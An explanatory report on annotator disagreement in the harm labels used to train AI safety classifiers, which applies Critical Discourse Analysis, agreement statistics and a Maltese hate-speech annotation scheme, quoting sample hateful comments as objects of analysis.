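# Critical Discourse Analysis and annotator disagreement in the harm labels that train AI safety classifiers

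## How harm labels are made and why annotators are assumed to be neutral

A safety classifier is a model that flags or blocks harmful text written by a user or an AI system. It learns what counts as harmful from harm labels, which annotators give to example texts to mark them as toxic, hateful, offensive or unsafe. The annotators are mostly people, though language models now do a growing share of the work. Annotators often disagree, and the usual practice is to treat their disagreement as noise and remove it. Critical Discourse Analysis (CDA) is a family of approaches in linguistics that study how text and talk express and reproduce power and ideology. CDA implies that disagreement about harm should instead follow a pattern, because people interpret text through beliefs they share with their social group. Whether it does bears on whose judgement of harm a classifier applies.

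Suppose someone comments on a news story about immigration, "They should learn the language before they ask for anything." One annotator reads this as a blunt opinion about integration policy and marks it acceptable. Another thinks it expresses contempt for immigrants as a group and portrays them as beggars, so marks it hateful. Both annotators read the comment carefully and understood its words. Somebody still has to turn their two labels into one before the comment can be used to train a classifier.

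### From guidelines to a trained classifier

Work on a dataset starts with guidelines that tell annotators what to look for, but there are no standard guidelines. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024), a review of 492 datasets of hateful communication, notes that researchers, legal scholars and practitioners have never agreed on a single definition. Guidelines also differ in what they ask annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks annotators for their own view ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"), from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to set that view aside and apply a written rule.

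*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, is a fairly typical example of how annotators produce harm labels. The researchers gave crowdworkers definitions and worked examples of three labels: hateful, offensive and normal. They ran a pilot with 621 workers and kept 253, aiming to find people who could classify posts accurately, which assumes that an accurate answer exists. Three annotators then labelled each post, and any label that at least two of them chose became the post's label. In 919 cases all three chose differently, and the researchers left those posts out of their analysis. In seven of the eleven hate and abuse datasets that Röttger and colleagues surveyed, at most about three people labelled each text.

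The last step is training, in which an algorithm adjusts the classifier until it gives each text's winning label a high probability. A post that all three annotators called hateful gets the same label in training as one that two called hateful and one called normal.

Teams combine annotators' labels in different ways. AEGIS 2.0, a dataset for training safety classifiers, relied on about twelve trained annotators who, according to *Aegis2.0* (2025), worked without seeing one another's labels. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) took the majority of those labels and counted every tie as unsafe, which is a defensible rule but still a value judgment. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, averaged its ratings instead. It showed each comment to between three and ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development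 of AI*, so a model could learn to predict 70% for a comment that seven of ten raters had labeled "toxic".

Labels of this kind can influence research far removed from the people who gave them. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that closes at the end of 2026, became a standard tool for researchers. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used it to filter language models' training text and 61 that used it to evaluate the models. Jigsaw did not document the annotators' demographics or the labelling procedures, so outsiders cannot establish whose sense of what is toxic shaped that work.

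The labels used for a more recent classifier still often depend on one person's reading. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts that were hard for an earlier model to classify, with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators wrote down what they thought the user wanted and rated each prompt on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful", which the team then collapsed to safe or harmful. More than one person labelled 225 of the 1,275 prompts; for the other 1,050, one annotator's reading was treated as ground truth. The new labels matched the prompts' existing labels in only 72% of cases. During one form of training, the model received no reward for an answer whose harm label differed from the annotator's.

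Language models also label texts. *GLiGuard* (2026) kept an existing dataset's safe and unsafe labels and used GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe texts into 14 categories of harm. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) had several language models vote on each text and discarded any text without a majority. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a wider shift from people producing labels to people checking a machine's suggestions. People who check suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones.

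Preference data record which of two AI answers an annotator thinks is better, and the annotator need not call either one harmful. Developers commonly fit a reward model to these choices, which gives each answer a single score, with preferred answers scoring higher. If 70% of annotators prefer a cautious answer and 30% a frank one, the dissent narrows the gap between the two scores but does not produce a separate set of scores for the people who wanted frankness. Training the AI to earn higher scores still moves it towards caution.

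### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage misleads when one label is rare, because two people who mark nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time whatever standards they hold. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. For each text, count the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label, and average over all texts to get the observed agreement, P_o. Then take each label's share of all the labels given, square the shares and add them up. The sum is P_e, the agreement to expect from annotators who label at random in those proportions. Kappa is

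κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of safety classification, three people judged whether chatbot responses to various attacks were safe. They were unanimous on 92% of responses to one kind of attack and 93% of responses to another, but kappa was 0.527 for the first set and 0.893 for the second. If all three people labelled every response, these figures imply that pairs of annotators agreed about 95% of the time in both sets. Nearly all the labels in the first set were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement there, compared with about 56% in the second.

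Kappa measures how much annotators differ, but not why. A low value can come from careless work, vague guidelines or sincere differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue that when a task invites personal views, an agreement statistic like kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the dataset. When annotators must instead apply a written rule, disagreement indicates that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

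### The neutral-annotator assumption

Majority voting makes sense if annotators' departures from the correct label are independent errors that cancel out when labels are combined. This neutral-annotator assumption has three parts: each text has one correct label; each annotator is more likely to give that label than to miss it; and, given the correct label, one annotator's mistake does not change the chance that another will make the same mistake. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) trace aggregation to the first two parts, that a single correct label exists and that the majority (or an expert) probably has it. Munir and colleagues call this view of annotators the "noisy sensor".

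If all three parts hold, voting works well. Suppose that every annotator is right with probability 0.7. A majority vote among three annotators is then right 78% of the time, among eleven 92%, and among 101 more than 99.99%. For three annotators to produce a wrong majority, at least two must mislabel the same text. When mistakes are independent, it becomes less likely that more than half the panel will do so as the panel grows. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it matters for annotation because people do misread posts and click the wrong button.

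More elaborate methods keep the core of the assumption. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a family of them to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each annotator's error rates together with the hidden true labels. Such a model allows some annotators to be better than others, but it still assumes that each text has one true label and counts departures from that label as unreliability. A person who consistently holds a minority view may therefore look like a bad annotator.

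Voting also persists partly out of habit. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that annotation platforms developed around a single label per item, and that most later systems kept this convention although alternatives were feasible.

The assumption fails in this invented example. An annotator pool has two groups: each member of the larger group (70% of the pool) would flag a certain post as harmful with probability 0.3, and each member of the smaller group (30%) would flag it with probability 0.8. An annotator drawn at random flags the post with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. The table gives the chance that a majority flags it, for panels of different sizes.

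| Annotators on the panel | Larger group only | Smaller group only | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 22% | 90% | 43% |
| 11 | 8% | 99% | 37% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 16% |

With three annotators, the label is close to a coin toss and depends mostly on who happened to be available. With 101, the label is stable, but it reflects the larger group's reading. The extra annotators make us more certain about the composition of the pool but tell us nothing more about the post. If the smaller group made up more than 40% of the pool, the average would pass one half and a large panel would flag the post almost every time, even though nobody had changed their mind.

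The theory needs annotators who are only mildly fallible, but no choice of correct label makes this true of both groups. If the correct label is "harmful", members of the larger group are wrong more often than right, and if it is "not harmful", the same is true of the smaller group. Their errors also stop being independent once the same people label many posts of this kind, because members of a group will tend to depart from the correct label together. Averaging the labels, as Jigsaw does, preserves the figure of 0.45, but nobody in the pool holds that probability.

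A researcher could not see any of this from the votes on this one post, because three votes from randomly drawn members of the mixed pool follow the same distribution as three votes from identical people who each flag the post with probability 0.45. To tell the two pools apart, the researcher has to follow the same annotators across many posts or know something about them.

Prabhakaran and colleagues examined an existing set of texts that 1,481 people had labelled as positive or negative in tone. About a third of the annotators showed very low agreement with the majority label. Carelessness could explain this, but agreement also varied by race. White annotators agreed with the majority at an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators at 0.37. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26. Differences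 by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

### How common disagreement is

Annotator disagreement in HateXplain is too common to be a minor concern. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual votes and found that annotators had split on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. All of these were 2–1 votes, because the training set excludes posts on which all three annotators differed. In the test set, posts labelled "offensive" were the most contested, with annotators splitting on 67.9% of them, compared with 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal ones.

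Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on the majority labels, which did not show where annotators had disagreed. The classifier matched the majority label on 80% of the test posts with unanimous votes, but on only 58% of those with split votes. When annotators were split between hateful and offensive and the classifier's answer differed from the majority label, its average confidence in that answer was still 0.71.

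Muhumuza and colleagues read the disagreement as a difference of values: annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. They point out that annotators disagreed over that line on 42.6% of the contested test posts. This is weaker support than it may look, because on the other 57% annotators disagreed over whether the post was normal or harmful in some way, which is the line a safety classifier mostly has to draw. "Offensive" is also the middle category, so even random slips to a neighbouring label would produce many disagreements involving it.

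The better evidence comes from the words annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some highlighted identical words. People who had not read the post would be unlikely to overlap this much. But a slur stands out to everyone, and two annotators can highlight the same slur and still disagree because one of them misunderstood the definitions.

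Annotators may also disagree because they are simply inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a classifier's prediction differed from the official label, and judged the label problematic in 335. Some of those labels were surely mistakes. But the specialists also had their own views about where hatred begins, and they reviewed only posts where the prediction and the label already differed.

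The votes in HateXplain do not show whether annotators' beliefs explain their disagreements. Muhumuza and colleagues could link votes to individual annotators but did not know who they were or what they believed, and they concede that a 2–1 split might reflect one person's misreading. When two annotators call a post about refugees hateful and the third calls it merely offensive, the dataset does not record their views on refugees.

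## What Critical Discourse Analysis says about readers and what follows for labels

If CDA is right, an annotator's beliefs about refugees should affect how they label a post about refugees. Most of the theory comes from two linguists: Norman Fairclough, who describes what readers bring to a text, and Teun van Dijk, who describes the mental steps that lead from a group's beliefs to what one of its members says or writes.

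### What readers bring to a text

Fairclough calls the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that a reader brings to a text "members' resources". They include the meanings of words, the usual shape of a story, and expectations about how certain kinds of people behave. According to *Critical discourse analysis in practice*, a set of lecture notes on Fairclough's method, readers interpret a text by combining the cues in its wording with their own resources.

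Fairclough (1995), in *Critical discourse analysis*, uses the sentence "The Soviet threat cost the West dear" to show how much readers can add. The writer asserts that the West suffered a heavy loss but not that there was a threat. The word "the" prompts readers to assume there was one. Readers who already believe in the threat will hardly notice the assumption, while a sceptic may object to it. Fairclough holds that ideologies are generally assumptions of this kind, taken as given in a text.

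Some assumptions go unnoticed because they have come to look like common sense, a process that Fairclough calls naturalisation. One of his examples is a police interview with a woman who has come to report a rape. She asks one of the two male officers why she would frighten him, and he replies, "you're female and you've probably got a hell of a temper". This only works as an answer if the listener supplies the idea that women tend to have bad tempers. Fairclough finds three more unstated assumptions in the interview:

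- Frightened people show their fear, so a woman who looks calm was not afraid.
- Someone who once shouted in the street could have done so again, even though she was ill the first time.
- A woman who willingly goes somewhere that sex "might be expected to occur" has agreed to it.

Fairclough places these assumptions on a scale of naturalisation, with beliefs that every member of a community takes as given at the far end. The assumptions about women's tempers and about consent were only partly naturalised when he wrote in the 1980s, because feminists had attacked both. He thought the assumptions about visible fear and fixed character were much more naturalised, and so harder to recognise as ideological.

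If annotators marked each remark in the transcript that demeans the woman, they would probably split over the remark about her temper, and few would flag the inference from her calm manner. On this view, disagreement shows where people still dispute an assumption. Unanimity could mean that a remark is harmless, or that nobody in the annotator pool questions the assumption behind it. A high kappa therefore does not prove that the annotators were neutral.

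### From ideology to label

In *Discourse-Cognition-Society*, van Dijk describes the steps that lead from shared belief to individual expression. The first is ideology, the basic beliefs that a social group shares about its identity, norms, interests and relations with other groups. Ideologies are abstract, and people apply them to particular issues through shared attitudes. A nationalist ideology, for example, may support the attitude that immigration should fall.

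Someone who reads about an event builds a mental model of who did what, where and why, which can include opinions and emotions. Van Dijk places these models in the part of memory that holds a person's own experiences. They draw on group attitudes and general knowledge, and also on things that happened only to that person, so two members of one group can read the same story differently.

Readers and speakers also form a context model, a mental picture of the communicative situation they are in. It covers the setting, the participants, their roles and goals, and what each of them already knows. The context model controls how much of an opinion a person expresses and in what form. Sometimes a person withholds an opinion entirely because expressing it would be out of place or would defeat their purpose.

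Van Dijk was writing about speech and text, but a harm label also fits at the end of this chain, as a very narrow expression of opinion. An annotator reads a post, forms a mental model of what it describes, decides what the job requires and clicks a button.

The earlier comment under a news story about immigration said, "They should learn the language before they ask for anything." The writer assumes that immigrants ask for things and implies that they have not learned the language. Two annotators, here called Ruth and Daniel, disagreed about the comment.

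Ruth's friends and family believe that belonging to a nation means sharing its language and customs. They share the attitude that newcomers should adapt first and claim support afterwards. The comment reminds Ruth of her grandfather, who went to evening classes after his factory shifts, and she pictures someone who has not made the effort. She sees her job as catching abuse, and she reads the comment as an opinion about policy, so she marks it acceptable.

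Daniel's circle believes that majorities owe minorities equal treatment and often withhold it. Their attitude to immigration is that immigrants get blamed for needing what everyone needs. Daniel thinks of a neighbour who speaks the language well but was still told by a clerk to come back with an interpreter. He reads the comment as the same insult. He thinks his job includes catching contempt as well as slurs, so he marks the comment hateful.

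Suppose the guidelines now require both of them to flag only slurs and threats. Daniel may mark the comment acceptable without changing how he reads it. His label would then match Ruth's, but their readings would still differ. A researcher who had only the labels would count this as agreement.

In this story, the annotators' ethnicity, class and sex affected their labels only through what each person believed, remembered or took the task to be. This illustrates van Dijk's most important claim for the study of labels, that social structures and discourse structures are not directly linked. He criticises sociolinguists and most other critical discourse analysts for assuming that they are and, in his view, leaving the connection as an unexplained correlation.

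Van Dijk (2006), in *Discourse, context and cognition*, argues the point using Tony Blair's March 2003 speech asking the House of Commons to support military action in Iraq. If the office of prime minister determined what its holder said, every prime minister in the same situation would have given the same speech. Blair's office affected his words because he knew he held it and was speaking in that role. Van Dijk applies the same reasoning to gender, class, ethnicity and power, and to understanding as well as speaking. If women in a dataset flagged more posts than men did, he would still want to know what the women believed, remembered or understood differently.

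### Five predictions about labels

Fairclough and van Dijk did not write about label data. The predictions below are this report's inferences from their theory, so if one fails, the inference may be wrong rather than the theory.

The most basic prediction is the group prediction, that disagreement follows annotators' social groups. If ideologies belong to groups, people who share an ideology should tend to depart from the majority label on the same posts and in the same direction. This prediction is also the easiest to satisfy, because groups differ in many ways besides ideology, including age, education and how much time they can spend on each post.

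Van Dijk's denial of direct links leads to the belief prediction, which is that measured beliefs predict labels better than demographic categories do. For example, suppose that group membership affects labels only through one belief and that the relationships are linear. If group membership correlates with the belief at 0.4 and the belief correlates with the labels at 0.5, then group membership correlates with the labels at only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

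Researchers cannot measure beliefs perfectly, which narrows the gap between beliefs and group membership as predictors of labels. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and random measurement error multiplies the belief's correlation with labels by the square root of that share. In this example, group membership would be the better predictor only if reliability fell below 0.16, which would be very poor for a questionnaire. But the example assumes that one belief explains the whole link between group membership and labels, which is too simple. Mental models also contain knowledge and experience, and a person who has had a slur shouted at them knows something about it that an ideology scale does not measure. Demographic categories may therefore add some information even when the belief prediction is right.

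Readers have to supply more of the meaning when a writer hints at something than when the writer spells it out. The implicitness prediction is therefore that ideological disagreement is greatest where the harm is implied rather than stated. Readers need to draw on their members' resources only a little to interpret a threat with a slur in it, but much more to interpret the comment about learning the language.

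A fair test of this prediction has to measure whether beliefs predict the labels more strongly on implicit posts. More total disagreement on those posts would prove little, because annotators of every persuasion may give an explicit threat the highest possible rating, which leaves no room for disagreement, and implied harm may simply be harder to understand. Naturalisation also sets a limit, because annotators who all share a post's unstated assumption will agree about the post however much it implies.

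The direction prediction is that readers see less harm in texts that fit their ideology and more in texts that oppose it. Van Dijk observes that ideologies generally present the in-group favourably and outsiders unfavourably. He discusses how politicians and journalists often describe immigrants as arriving in "waves", which likens people to water in which the reader might drown. A reader who shares the fear may see an ordinary figure of speech, while one who does not may see a slur on a whole population. The prediction has to hold for readers on both sides, so Ruth, who is lenient towards the comment about learning the language, should be harsher than Daniel on a comment that calls everyone worried about immigration an ignorant bigot.

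Finally, the task prediction, which comes from the context model, is that the same person labels differently when the instructions or the annotator's role change. Van Dijk remarks that Blair would not say at home, as he did in Parliament, "I do not disrespect the views in opposition to mine". Likewise, an annotator giving a researcher a personal view is in a different situation from one applying a company's rule, even if the post and the person's opinion of it are identical. This gives a psychological reason for Röttger and colleagues' distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling.

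### A test model

Some people are simply stricter than others, and strictness alone can produce a lot of disagreement. To separate it from what CDA predicts, a researcher can treat each rating as a sum:

rating = post + annotator strictness + (annotator's ideology × content of the post) + error

or, for annotator i and post j,

y_ij = p_j + s_i + β·b_i·c_j + e_ij

Here p_j is how harmful the post seems to annotators on average, and s_i is how far above or below average the annotator tends to rate all posts. b_i is the annotator's ideology, c_j is the post's political content, and β sets how strongly the two combine. The error e_ij covers slips and passing moods. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum can give the log-odds that an annotator flags the post.

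Suppose annotators rate harm from 0 to 10. An annotator's ideology is +1 if they want less immigration and −1 if they oppose restrictions, and the content of posts is scored the same way. Let β be −1.5, so that a match between annotator and post lowers the rating by 1.5 points and a mismatch raises it by 1.5. If both posts have an average rating of 5 and nobody makes errors, the ratings are as follows.

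| Annotator | Strictness | Ideology | Comment about learning the language | Comment about ignorant bigots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | +1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Daniel | 0 | −1 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| A strict annotator with no leaning | +1.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Ruth and Daniel are three points apart on each comment, but both average 5. A model in which annotators differ only in strictness would rate them as equally strict and count their disagreement as error. Such a model assumes that the gap between two annotators is the same on every comment, whereas CDA implies that the gap changes with the content and can reverse. Modeling this requires the interaction term, the product of ideology and content.

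The table also shows why a good test needs posts whose content varies, ideally with some that offend each side. Daniel and the strict annotator give identical ratings to the comment about learning the language. If every post in a dataset attacks immigrants, c_j never changes, so β·b_i·c_j is a fixed amount for each annotator and the model cannot distinguish it from strictness.

The five predictions correspond to different parts of the model. If the group prediction is right, average ideology differs between social groups, and the labels differ as a result through the product. If the belief prediction is right, the model fits better when b_i comes from a questionnaire than when a demographic category is used instead. The direction prediction requires β to be negative. The implicitness prediction requires β to be further from zero for posts that imply harm, and the task prediction allows β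 to change with the instructions.

An annotator's strictness may also have an ideological source. Someone who believes strongly in free speech may flag very little, whatever the target. CDA could explain that, but an easygoing person might flag just as little, so differences in strictness are weak evidence for the theory.

### Rival explanations

Carelessness is the most obvious alternative explanation. An annotator who rushes will give unstable labels and may contradict them if shown the same post again. Carelessness can even produce differences between groups, if one group is paid less or works late at night. But it doesn't explain why people who want less immigration would be lenient towards one comment and harsh towards its opposite. The interaction term is therefore a much better way to rule out carelessness than a comparison of groups.

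Ambiguity is harder to separate from CDA's explanation of disagreement because both can apply to the same comment. If annotators can't tell whether a comment is sarcastic, they will split over it, and seeing more of the conversation may settle the matter. If missing information is the only cause, annotators' beliefs should not predict which label they choose. But readers also rely more on their members' resources when a text is ambiguous. If a researcher finds that Ruth and Daniel each resolve an unclear comment in line with their politics, that is evidence for both explanations.

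If unclear guidelines cause disagreement, we should see it near the boundary between two labels, such as "hateful" and "offensive", and see less of it once somebody clarifies the rule. The task prediction is therefore a weak test on its own, since new instructions could change labels under almost any theory. Measuring how β changes is more useful. If a clearer rule reduces disagreement between Ruth and Daniel no more than between two people with the same politics, the problem was probably the wording. If it mainly reduces the disagreement that tracks politics, the annotators had been relying on their beliefs where the rule was unclear.

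The most serious alternative to CDA is the ordinary social psychology of attitudes, which also predicts that people who dislike immigrants will find fewer anti-immigrant comments offensive. An account based on personal attitudes makes the same group, belief and direction predictions as CDA. It can also accommodate the task prediction, because people adjust what they reveal to suit their audience. Van Dijk distinguishes his theory from much of this research, which he says confuses attitudes with personal opinions. For him, attitudes belong to groups, and individuals derive their opinions from them. Researchers can rarely separate the two by giving each annotator a questionnaire about immigration. Confirming most of the five predictions would therefore show that annotators are not neutral, but not that CDA is the best explanation.

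CDA would be distinctive for its account of power. Fairclough reserves "ideology" for ideas that help to reproduce domination, and objects to using it neutrally as another word for worldview. Van Dijk defines it more loosely, so that any group with interests can have an ideology. On Fairclough's view, Ruth's and Daniel's readings need not be symmetrical. Assumptions that favour a dominant group should pass as common sense even among some of the people they disadvantage. This should seldom happen with assumptions that favour a subordinate group.

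Naturalisation makes this difficult to detect in labels. In the test model, whatever all the annotators share is included in p_j, the average harm of the post, so it does not show up as disagreement. A researcher could instead compare annotator pools from different countries or decades, or state the hidden assumption, for example "this comment assumes that immigrants do not speak the language", and see whether people change their labels. A change would be some evidence of naturalisation, though annotators might also take the statement as a hint about the answer the researcher wants.

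CDA also examines the institution that asks the question. Fairclough discusses a lesson in which a teacher holds up objects, asks the class what they are and approves the answers. The rules about who may ask and who must answer reflect a view of how teachers and pupils relate. Similarly, in annotation an employer writes the question, fixes the permitted answers and may dismiss workers who get test items wrong, much as the HateXplain team screened its workers in a pilot. Workers who want to keep the job have a reason to learn what the employer counts as harmful. Some of the agreement in a dataset may come from that, and a theory based only on annotators' private attitudes would not account for it.

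### Objections to CDA

Linguists have criticized CDA on grounds that matter when applying it to labels. Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, accepts many of its observations but argues that its reasoning tends to be circular, because analysts infer people's beliefs from their language and then explain the language by those beliefs. He cites an earlier complaint by Sharrock and Anderson that such analysts know from the start which political position they will find. Stubbs concludes that researchers need independent, non-linguistic evidence of what people believe and how they behave.

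Research on labels can fall into the same circular reasoning. A researcher might see that Daniel flags five comments about immigrants, conclude that he has pro-immigrant beliefs, and then use those beliefs to explain the five labels. This explains nothing, because the labels are the only evidence for the beliefs. Datasets that record annotators' beliefs separately from their labels, such as those that combine belief scales with ratings of racist posts, can provide the independent evidence that Stubbs asked for. Van Dijk suggests other methods for studying context models, including priming experiments, recall tasks, thinking aloud and later interviews, though he concedes that introspection is unreliable.

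A questionnaire is made of language, so it does not strictly meet Stubbs's demand for non-linguistic evidence. But one of his proposed case studies uses interviews with members of the National Trust for Scotland about what "heritage" means to them, which suggests that he cares more about whether evidence is independent than whether it is non-linguistic. Some belief scales are more independent of the labelling task than others. If a scale measures whether annotators think people are too quick to call things racist, and the task is to label whether a post is racist, a strong correlation is unsurprising. Scales about discrimination in housing or work provide a more demanding test.

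Stubbs also asks how language use changes habitual thought, and whether repetition makes an idea seem natural. Label data can show that beliefs affect how people read, but they are little help in testing CDA's further claim that newspapers, politicians and other powerful speakers shape those beliefs. Van Dijk admits that psychologists know little about how memory stores attitudes. Even if all five predictions succeeded, the half of the theory about how beliefs form would remain untested.

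Henry Widdowson, a harsher critic, objects that critical discourse analysts assume how readers respond instead of studying it. In a review of Fairclough's work that Stubbs quotes, he complains that "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Roger Fowler, who helped found critical linguistics, which preceded CDA, conceded that "the reader simply is not theorized" in much of this work. Fairclough largely accepts the point about readers and acknowledges that his own papers rarely deal with how people consume texts. But he warns against abandoning textual analysis for audience studies, because an interpretation depends on both the text and the reader.

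Labels partly make up for this neglect, since they record many people's responses to the same texts. They also allow the comparisons and larger samples that Stubbs found missing from CDA. But annotators are unusual readers. They work for pay, often see a comment without the conversation around it, and must choose from a short list of answers. According to van Dijk's theory, an annotator therefore has a different context model from someone who comes across the comment in daily life, so a label is only indirect evidence of how the comment affects its ordinary audience.

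The remaining objection, made by Jef Verschueren, is that a critical discourse analyst has no privileged reading of a text. Stubbs argues similarly that if no text is disinterested, neither is the analyst's interpretation. Fairclough replies that calling a text ideological is first of all a claim that it helps to maintain relations of power, which does not require a special view of the truth. He adds that everybody has to make judgements of truth, and that intellectuals should offer theirs for public debate. *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning*, a later account of his approach, openly connects critique with political action.

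This reply answers only part of the objection. An analyst has to decide what the comment about learning the language implies before claiming that it maintains one group's power over another, and Ruth and Daniel disagree about what it implies. The analyst's label therefore cannot be treated as the correct answer when judging theirs. Any labelling scheme built on CDA has the same problem, including one for Maltese newspaper comments, because somebody has to decide which categories matter.

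It also affects the test model, because somebody has to score the content of each post and decide whether its harm is stated or implied. If the researchers do this alone, their politics may influence c_j and produce the pattern they hoped to find. They can reduce this risk by finalizing the scores before they see any harm labels, and by giving the scoring to people of different politics who take no part in the labelling. If the scorers disagree about what a post implies, the researchers can test whether the result holds under each side's scores.

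## Maltese newspaper comments labelled with a scheme from Critical Discourse Analysis

Linguists at the University of Malta have used CDA to design the questions that annotators answer about hateful comments. In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) advise against asking annotators directly whether a comment is hate speech, because people set different thresholds and writers often only hint at their hostility. In their scheme, annotators instead answer narrower questions about the writer's attitude, whom it targets and how the writer expresses it. In a small pilot, people who answered these questions agreed more often than people who gave a yes-or-no verdict.

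### From close reading to narrower questions

The scheme grew out of C.O.N.T.A.C.T., a research project on hate speech and hate crime in several EU countries, which *Online hate speech in the European Union* (Assimakopoulos, Baider and Millar, 2017) describes. The Maltese team collected 2,239 comments on news stories about migrants and LGBTIQ+ people and analysed them with one of Fairclough's frameworks, as *Exploring Xenophobic and Homophobic Attitudes in Malta* (Assimakopoulos and Vella Muskat, 2017) explains. They first judged whether each comment was positive or negative towards the minority. MaltaToday's *Xenophobia more widespread than homophobia, Malta study shows* reports that 32.3% of comments on migration stories were negative and 16% positive, compared with 19% negative and 24% positive on LGBTIQ stories.

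The team then read each negative comment closely for slurs, metaphors, stereotypes, jokes and veiled threats. These readings were the team's own interpretations and were too detailed for several annotators to repeat, so nobody measured agreement on them.

One commenter wrote that "Malta simply has not got the room to keep receiving these people". The comment contains no slur or insult, and Malta is small. Assimakopoulos and colleagues argue that "these people" nevertheless divides people into an "us" who belong on the island and deserve its resources, and a "them" who do not. Readers have to supply most of that from their members' resources, the background knowledge and assumptions they bring to a text. Someone who already takes the division for granted may see only a remark about land area.

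Vella Muskat (2024), in *Xenophobic Hate Speech in Malta*, later studied comments from the *Times of Malta* newspaper and found that they consistently presented the Maltese as protectors with dwindling resources and migrants as unwelcome guests. That makes the team's reading of the "room" comment more plausible. But a pattern across many comments doesn't show what one writer meant, and Vella Muskat was on the team that produced the original reading.

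At the other extreme, a commenter suggested having a woman execute Muslim migrants, because they would then expect to be shut out of heaven. Assimakopoulos and colleagues see such comments as lying on a continuum, and borrow a four-point scale from Cortese to describe it:

- Unintentional discrimination, such as using an outdated name for a group without meaning to offend.
- Conscious discrimination, such as calling migrants "invaders".
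- Incitement to hatred, such as claiming that migrants bring contagious diseases.
- Incitement to violence, such as calling for a group's execution.

Hate speech laws mostly cover the last two, but in everyday use people may apply the term to all four. Two annotators can therefore understand a comment in the same way and still disagree about whether to call it hate speech. The Maltese scheme avoids the term. Annotators answer these questions instead:

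1. Does the comment communicate a positive, negative or neutral attitude?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is that because of the person's link to a group? Which group?
3. How does the writer express the attitude? Annotators tick any that apply: derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion or threat. If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

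The researchers use the answers to place the comment on the scale. A suggestion counts as incitement to hatred, and a threat or a call for violence counts as incitement to violence. The remaining strategies fall on the two lower points of the scale. The researchers also decide which targets count. Criticism of the Church or of the Maltese is not hate speech under the scheme, because Maltese law does not protect those groups.

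Assimakopoulos and colleagues propose distinguishing conscious from unintentional discrimination by looking at how many annotators notice it. They reason that unintentional discrimination tends to go unnoticed, so wide agreement points to a conscious insult. This treats disagreement as information, as CDA analysts would recommend, but it infers what the writer intended from how many readers noticed. If most annotators share a prejudice, they may overlook discrimination that the writer intended.

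### The pilot

The pilot had 24 annotators, mostly academics and students, in two groups of 12 balanced for age and gender. Everyone labelled the same 15 comments. The researchers had used their earlier analysis to pick three that incited violence against migrants, three that discriminated without incitement, three that were negative about something else, three that were positive about migrants and three that were ambiguous.

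The first group read the definition of hate speech in Malta's Criminal Code and decided whether each comment met it. The second group answered the new questions without giving a verdict. To compare the groups, the researchers inferred a verdict of hate speech if the annotator had called the comment negative, named a minority as its target and ticked "suggestion" or "threat".

Pairs of annotators agreed 76.8% of the time in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69, which is from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement on a common scale. These values are probably Randolph's kappa, mislabelled as Fleiss'. The paper lists Randolph's kappa as 0.48 and 0.58, but that measure sets chance agreement between two labels at one half, which gives (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 for the first group and (0.846 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.69 for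 the second. Fleiss' kappa also cannot be higher than Randolph's when there are two labels, because its chance agreement is never below one half.

If the paper swapped the two rows, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.58. That is a smaller gain, and both values count as moderate. If "hate speech" was the rarer label, these values also imply that it made up about a third of the first group's labels and about a quarter of the second group's. The new scheme may therefore have changed how much hate speech the annotators found as well as how often they agreed.

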